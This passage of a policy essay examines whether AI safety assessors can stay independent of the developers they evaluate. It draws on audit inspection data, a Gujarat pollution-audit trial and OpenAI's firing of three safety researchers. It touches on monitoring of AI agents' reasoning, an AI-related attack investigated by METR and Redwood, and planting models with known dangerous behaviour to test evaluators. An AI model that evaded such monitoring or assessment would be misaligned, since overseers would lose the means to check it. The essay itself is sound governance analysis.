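| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
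| Inspected audits with serious deficiencies | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

In 2025, inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each of the four firms. They found faults in 5% of those at Deloitte and EY, the lowest rate, and 13% at KPMG, the highest of the four. The rates at two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were 34% and 33%. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66% of the inspected audits of brokerage firms. Inspectors mostly pick audits that look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

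The latest improvement may not be real. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) puts the odds that chance alone explains the drop from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000. EY, whose rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. The post suggests that inspectors may have become more lenient. The Trump administration has replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, and according to the post, the new board may have removed findings after the firms objected.

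He admits this is speculation. An 8% rate looks less strange given that the rate was 12% in 2020. The inspectors may also have chosen different kinds of audits to inspect in 2025. The rate depends on how strict the inspectors are as well as how careful the auditors are, and outsiders can't easily separate the two.

Financial auditors have licences, detailed standards and decades of practice, yet even the Big Four fell short in a fifth of their audits inspected in 2024. The first auditors of AI companies probably won't do better. Whoever inspects their work will also need protection from pressure, because developers and assessors would both benefit from a lenient inspector.

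### Who pays AI assessors?

METR has avoided taking fees from the companies it assesses. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026). It accepted no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI provided computing credits for the work. The credits were worth less than 1% of the new commitments, so they seem unlikely to have swayed METR.

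METR still depends on its funders. Donors who fund research on the dangers of AI may be more interested in alarming results than reassuring ones. However, METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, which is some evidence against this worry.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent. But it says there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks what happens to an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" A small firm with one large client has more to lose than Accenture, which could easily do without the assessment fee itself.

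Individual assessors can have conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some may come from AI companies and hold shares that they usually can't sell for a certain period. If a critical report cut a developer's value by 5%, an assessor with $2 million of its shares would lose $100,000. She might also want to work there again. OpenAI's programme includes cooling-off periods, but there is little evidence on how much the prospect of a job affects what AI assessors write.

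Strict rules on independence would shrink an already small field. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord took a team of six, as Anthropic has, they would need 36 people. Kevin Werbach, who runs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now".

Independent evaluators are starting to raise money. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. But training people to assess a frontier developer takes longer than raising money, and the developers are competing to hire the same people.

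### Influence without payment

Developers can influence assessors even when they don't pay them. In September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have changed.

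Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

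Such clauses are common when a technology company shares secrets with another firm. In AI, however, a detail of how a company trained its model could be both a secret that would help a competitor and evidence of why the model misbehaves.

METR and Redwood have described how this pressure affected their report on the Hugging Face attack. After OpenAI commented on it, they edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said they stood by their findings and that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this worry had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

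They deserve credit for disclosing this. METR had no fee to lose, so this is also strong evidence that access can influence an unpaid assessor. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even when nobody says so.

Even if a pooled fund paid the assessor, the developer could still refuse to let the assessor back in. A legal right of access would help more. Illinois auditors will have one from 2028, but the developer will still choose the auditor.

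### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak say the company objected to how they had dealt with outside safety groups.

*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post by Korbak, METR's contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

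Balesni gave a similar account. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI said it encourages internal criticism and is forgiving of good-faith mistakes, but declined to discuss the details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

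The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that three safety researchers fired by OpenAI had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond this.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its own evidence and outsiders can't check whether the three broke a confidentiality rule or whether the company usually fires people for doing so. Even if they did break a real rule, their concerns could still be legitimate, and the company could still have enforced the rule more harshly because they were critics.

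Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. METR has since become one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, though with a narrower remit than it had proposed.

The dismissals could make assessments less informative even if OpenAI acted fairly. Balesni told his followers that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. His account is second-hand and he is in a dispute with the company, but the fear is understandable. An engineer who doesn't know what three well-regarded colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest not to tell an assessor anything.

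Written rules would help if they said which subjects employees may discuss and with whom. OpenAI's list of approved contacts gives the people on it some protection, but everyone else may conclude that they should keep quiet. The day before Anthropic announced METR's access, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to Reuters. Such interviews protect employees only if the company doesn't try to find out who said what.

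### Which remedies does the evidence support?

The Gujarat trial supports some of the proposed remedies much better than others.

| Remedy | Evidence from Gujarat | Main difficulty in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody else assigns the assessor | Part of the package that worked | Few qualified assessors |
| A common fund pays a fixed fee | Part of the package that worked | Developers may control the fund |
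| A second team repeats some of the work | Part of the package, with a hint that it helps by itself | Some judgements have no agreed right answer |
| Bonuses for accuracy | Part of the package in the second year, with a hint that they help | Needs reliable repeat checks |
| Licensing and rotation | Already in force when most of the false reporting happened | Government needs experts to run it |
| Bans on shares and side business | Not tested | Excludes some of the most skilled people |
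| Protection for employees who talk | Not tested | Companies have real secrets to protect |

Licensing can keep out incompetent assessors, and the threat of losing a licence may work better if somebody checks the reports. In Gujarat, the regulator barely looked at the reports because it assumed they were unreliable. But a licence gives little protection if the company can choose the most lenient licence holder, as the FRONTIER Act would allow developers to do.

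California has also moved towards licensing. CNBC reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. A registry lets the public see who is allowed to do the work, much as certification did in Gujarat.

Illinois bans financial interests between auditor and developer, and fees that depend on the audit's result. These rules would stop a company from paying extra for a clean report, but they wouldn't stop an auditor from being lenient to get hired again. Random assignment and central payment address that problem, which the Gujarat evidence suggests is the most important conflict.

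Koivula and Tlaie's proposal comes closer to what worked. They want AI companies to contribute to a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which in 2025 would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The fund would also limit how long an assessor could stay with one company and give assessors a protected way to report interference.

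The Frontier Model Forum, which the developers founded, would provide the initial funding and bring the members together. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes the reports about it could stop paying. A compulsory levy, with a public body choosing the assessors, would be harder for the companies to control, but it would require a law.

Even with few assessors available, someone other than the developer could choose among them. With only three suitable organisations, choosing at random would add little, but a regulator could appoint one for a fixed term of several years that the developer couldn't end early. The assessor would have time to learn how the company works and wouldn't need the company's approval to keep the job.

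In AI, too, a second team could redo a random fifth of an auditor's record checks or an evaluator's tests. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical scheme in which whoever is in charge secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could arrange for an approval to be missing from a set of records, or give evaluators a model with a known dangerous behavior. An evaluator who stopped testing early might then be caught.

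The trial is least informative about protecting employees, because the engineers in Gujarat could measure a plant's smoke without asking anyone who worked there. AI assessors often learn what to look for from staff, so even financially independent assessors could miss a serious problem if the people who knew about it were afraid to tell them.
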